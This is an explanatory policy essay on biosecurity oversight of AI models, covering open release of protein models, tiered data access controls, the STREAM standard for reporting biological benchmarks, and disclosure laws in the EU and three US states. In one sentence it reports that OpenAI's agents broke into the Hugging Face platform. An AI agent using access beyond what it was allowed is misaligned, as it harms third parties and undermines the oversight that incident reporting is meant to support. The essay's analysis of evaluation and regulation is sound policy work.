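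Academic biologists usually publish their models for the same reasons they publish their results. In Epoch AI's survey, 58% of models came with the code needed to run them, 46% with their training data, and 23% with open weights. Only 3.8% were available solely through a programming interface that lets the developer control access. Chan and colleagues think that developers often release models openly by default, without deliberately assessing the risk.

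Much of the field depends on that openness. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey were developed from another group's model, and 58 of them were based on ESM-2, a family of open protein models. Without ESM-2, each group would have needed the data, money and skill to train its own. Openness matters most to laboratories that cannot pay for commercial tools, including those in poorer countries that study local diseases.

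Open release also makes independent review easier. SecureBio needed OpenAI's permission to test GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, but anyone can test an open protein model for as long as they like and publish the result. Teran points out that companies such as Isomorphic Labs now keep their latest models private, which may prevent some misuse but leaves outsiders with little idea of what the models can do.

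A reviewer who finds a serious fault in an open model after release can only warn people about it, because the developer cannot correct the copies that users already have. There is therefore a stronger case for assessing these models before release than for assessing chatbots, although developers assess them far less often.

One middle course is "managed access" to biological tools. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a framework in which developers would judge a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. A growing number of companies already let people use design tools through a website without handing over the model. A university group could do the same in principle, but somebody would have to pay for the computers and the user checks for as long as the tool stayed in use.

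### Controlling the most sensitive data

If further training can undo an exclusion, controlling the data may be more effective. An international group of more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are distinct from the similarly named biosafety levels for laboratories.

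| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Certain traits of viruses likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Traits of altered viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones |

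Level 0 data would stay open. Higher levels would have progressively stricter controls, such as records of who used the data and download limits. The most sensitive data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which approved scientists send their code. They would get back only results that had passed a check, and could not take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. English researchers already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY, though nobody has shown that it works for training very large AI models.

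Controls on data might allow developers to release models more openly. If the data needed to restore a dangerous ability were hard to get, developers could be more confident that a model trained on filtered data would not regain that ability after release. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also points out that data can meet the usual scientific standards for sharing and still have access controls.

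But the proposal covers only newly created data and would leave existing public data public, so its benefit depends on new data being much more useful for misuse than old. Bloomfield and colleagues believe it will be, because they expect measurements of what a virus does to matter more than its sequence alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if large models can learn enough from such data. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who favours tiered access, says it is an open question how broad the controls need to be. Broader controls would be less likely to miss dangerous data but would affect many scientists who pose no risk.

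*Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), from Rosetta Commons, a community of protein-modelling laboratories, reports concern that badly designed safeguards could hold back science, especially for researchers with few resources who use open software to fight disease. A well-funded American university can fill in applications and rent secure computers more easily than a small public health laboratory can.

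Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, supports the general idea but argues that this exception would probably take effect too slowly. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using data on the virus well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that early research might have fallen into level 3 or 4, and an expert panel would have had to decide whether to release it before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The commentary therefore calls for exceptions that take effect quickly, without waiting for a committee.

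## What gets published, and what the law requires

Developers of leading language models usually publish the results of their biological tests, but few developers of protein and genome models do. Readers can judge a result only if they know how the developer obtained it. Companies used to decide how much to explain, but the European Union and three American states have now passed laws on disclosure. None of the three states requires companies to have their models tested by outsiders.

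### What a reader needs to know about a test

Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 60% on a virology test. That score is well above expert level if virologists score 22% on the same test, but well below it if they score 90%. The version of the model tested may also have refused a third of the questions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are tests with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring method. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. To develop it, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

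| Group | Criteria | What the developer should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test relates to, what score would rule that danger in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction | 9 | The number and type of questions, how the writers checked the answer key, and who or what marks the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
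| Model performance | 3 | Typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they worked, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

A developer gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the system card itself, even if a published paper on the test already contains it, so that readers have all the evidence in one place.

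The criterion on ruling dangers in or out is especially useful in biology, where high and low scores are not equally informative. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a developer that decides in advance how to interpret a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A lower score would mean the model almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting ability, while a higher score would be only minor evidence of that ability and would call for more tests. Deciding this in advance stops the developer from choosing a convenient interpretation after seeing the score.

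STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test, so a high STREAM score is not evidence that a model is safe. The standard also does not fully cover uplift trials or hands-on testing by experts.

### How three system cards scored in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, are counted once. Of these 23, eight were fully met by at least one company, another eight were at least partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none.

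Results for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was five of 19.

In OpenAI's report on o3, both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested that the newer model was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio ran the test in its recommended format, where the model must find every true statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it had used, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, and readers could not have known that the easier format might hide an improvement.

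None of the three companies published a sample question, fully described how it had tried to get the best performance from its model, or said what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans.

The three researchers who scored the reports had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might reasonably grade some items differently. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower.

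In 2025 the researchers urged OpenAI to publish more about the indicative thresholds it used internally. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra now gives an indicative threshold for each of the main biological tests, but readers still cannot work out which combination of results would have changed the verdict.

Anthropic's recent judgements on novel weapons rest mostly on long examinations by specialists, which STREAM was not designed to assess. As question tests become too easy for models, the standard will cover less of the relevant evidence unless it is extended.

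### What stays secret, and who can check it

Some public reports leave out details deliberately. BioTIER, for example, does not name the subject that most models failed to refuse. But secrecy can also hide a weak test or an embarrassing result, and readers cannot tell the reason from the omission alone.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the problem. A developer can publish a sample question with the pathogen's name and the technical details blacked out, so readers can still see the kind of task and the expected length of the answer. It can also give the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then makes a public statement about them. Under STREAM, a developer that does this does not lose marks for withholding sensitive details.

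A good notice of redaction would say what type of material was removed, why it was removed, who has seen the original, and whether the omission affects the conclusion. Existing rules each cover only part of this. California requires developers to describe and justify a redaction, as far as they can without defeating its purpose. STREAM adds a check by an outside party, and SecureBio's principles add a statement of whether the omission affects the conclusion.

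California permits redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law requires. The developer must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the provision does not require the developer to show it to anyone. Under the European code, developers must give the regulator an unredacted report unless national security law prevents it. The European regulator is therefore better able to notice if a company cites public safety to redact a bad result.

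### What the laws require

| Law | Biological testing | Outside testing | Publication and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess biological risk; the Code requires state-of-the-art tests | The Code requires it, with two exceptions | Full report to the regulator; public summary where necessary |
| California SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, by methods they choose | Not required, but they must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days |
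| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | No outside tests of models; annual outside audit of compliance from 2028 | Similar to California, but incident reports within 72 hours |

**The European Union.** The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce biological risks from general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The Act itself does not require outside testing. The first draft of the Code of Practice introduced that idea, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but GovAI notes that the European Commission also draws on the Code when judging companies that choose another way to comply.

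The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four risk categories that every signatory must examine. This category covers accidents as well as attacks, which partly addresses GovAI's complaint that assessments neglect accidents. Signatories must test both what their models can do and how well their safeguards withstand attack.

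Signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model. They can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. If they could not find one, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code gives reviewers much of what they have asked for. It says evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays from first access to final report, and SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only six. For testing after release, signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business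 days.

The Code also defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but does not specify how much paid work would create financial dependence. This could become a problem for SecureBio, which licenses tests to the companies whose models it reviews.

A signatory normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report covers much of what STREAM recommends. It includes all relevant test results, human baselines, at least five random examples of model answers from each test, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the conditions under which the signatory would no longer consider the risk acceptable. The signatory can send most of this up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The public may see only a summary, with sensitive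 material removed.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that these powers still leave important decisions hidden, such as when a company decides it has tested enough. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would reveal them without dictating them. The Code already partly addresses the problem, since signatories must record their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, but the public has no right to see those records.

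California's SB 53 applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain in the framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it uses outside assessors. For each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A company that used no outside assessors could comply by saying so.

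The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It excludes information that is public in "substantially similar form". Much of the concern about biology is that a model can gather scattered public facts that a novice would never find, and it is unclear whether the exclusion would cover an answer that does this.

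Releasing a model only to approved customers still counts as deployment under California law, so a restricted life-science model such as GPT-Rosalind would probably need a public report if it meets the computing threshold. Giving a model to an outside group mainly for evaluation does not count, so a developer can have a model reviewed before having to publish anything.

Incident reporting would miss many early warnings. Most of California's reportable incidents involve death, injury or other actual harm. The five cases of worrying use that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 would probably not have qualified, because they appear to have caused no harm. Europe's rules may also have gaps. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, an AI-sharing platform, but may not cover similar incidents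 in future.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's requirements for frameworks and model reports as identical. New York will also have a new oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

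New York's original bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped this requirement, and that California's final law has no such requirement either, although the state's own expert group had recommended audits. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that, after pressure from the technology industry, New York's final law was weaker than the version legislators had passed.

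**Illinois.** SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, borrows heavily from the California and New York laws but restores an audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that companies follow their frameworks.

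An audit of this kind checks whether a company kept its commitments and is not a biological evaluation. If a company promises to run four question-based tests, the auditor can check that it ran them but does not have to check whether they measure the danger. A company with a weak framework could pass while one with a more ambitious framework failed for missing one of its own targets, so audits could encourage companies to promise less. They would still be useful to biosecurity reviewers if they confirmed that a company had given outsiders the access it promised.

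None of these laws does much about specialised biological models. California's definition covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, which would exclude most protein and genome models, however much computing power was used to train them. The European position is less clear. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law for Now* argues that Commission guidelines may leave such models out, although the Act's text reflects concern about them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) also finds the Act's wording ambiguous, but concludes that ESM3's developer and others like it should have to assess and reduce dual-use risks.

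### GovAI's proposals for comparable reports

Even when two companies both comply with the European Code, their published results may not be comparable. In its October 2026 report, GovAI attributes this to differences in methods, baselines and formats. Two of the report's five priorities would make companies' claims easier to check, and the other three concern trusted access, safeguards and monitoring.

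One option is to report uplift in a standard format. Anthropic has reported ratios of scores on written plans, the Scale AI study reported an odds ratio, and Active Site compared completion rates in a laboratory, so ranking their figures would be meaningless. A standard format could include raw results for the model and comparison groups, the participants' training, the time allowed and the tools available to the comparison group. It would make the difference between a written plan and laboratory work obvious, though it would not make their results equivalent.

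Companies could also commit to a specific response for each capability threshold. A company might state, for example, that once a model can help novices make a known weapon, it will not release the model publicly until its filters have passed a particular test. Outsiders could then check whether the company kept its promise. OpenAI's policy of halting development of Critical models is less specific, because people could disagree about which safeguards would be adequate to resume. Specific promises can go out of date, so companies would need a way to revise them openly.

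GovAI makes nine recommendations in all. Some depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

### Whether outside testing should be compulsory

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that companies have an interest in how their results look. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which for five years obscured evidence about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a report, commissioned by California's governor, that concluded from the history of tobacco that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification.

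The argument for outside evaluation is especially strong in biology because much of the evidence has to stay secret. Readers cannot rerun a private test about pathogens as they could a public mathematics test, so somebody outside the company has to do it for them. Outsiders can find real faults, as SecureBio did when it discovered that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one hazardous task. But that review was voluntary, and a company that expected bad results could decline one. The think tank interface (2025) adds that outside assessment could help European companies by giving their customers confidence.

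Cost is only a partial objection to requiring evaluations. Laboratory trials like Active Site's are too slow and expensive to require for every model, but question tests and hands-on reviews are much quicker. The American laws impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the European Code offers smaller companies help from the AI Office.

Protecting secrets is a more serious problem, because a proper review needs a helpful-only model, and each outside group that receives one gives thieves another target. The Code requires evaluators to have good security and to protect confidential information, but a small non-profit may struggle to match a large company's defences. Reviewers could work on the developer's premises or equipment, though the developer would then have more control over their work.

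There may also be too few qualified people. A reviewer needs to understand both dangerous biology and the testing of language models, and the strictest rules on financial independence would exclude some of those who do. The Code allows for this shortage by exempting companies that cannot find an evaluator, but this means the duty could lapse just when demand is highest. Governments are competing for the same experts. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that it had won its contract with the AI Office as part of a consortium with GovAI and Nemesys Insights. SecureBio and GovAI staff also helped write STREAM, and evaluators would gain work from compulsory testing, so policymakers should not treat their support for stricter rules as disinterested.

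The remaining objection is the burden on developers. While the Code was being drafted, critics complained that frequent reports would take safety engineers away from more useful work, and that the proposed access for outsiders went far beyond normal practice. Reviews also take time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, and a 20-day review would have taken up roughly half the working days between them. A law that lists required tests could also force companies to keep running tests that every new model passes.

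These are good reasons not to require the same full review for every update, but much weaker reasons not to require an outside review of each company's most capable model, with the reviewer free to choose the tests. Only a handful of companies build such models, and several already let outsiders test some of their models voluntarily. A legal duty would mainly affect the companies that don't, and would stop the others from withdrawing access after a critical report.
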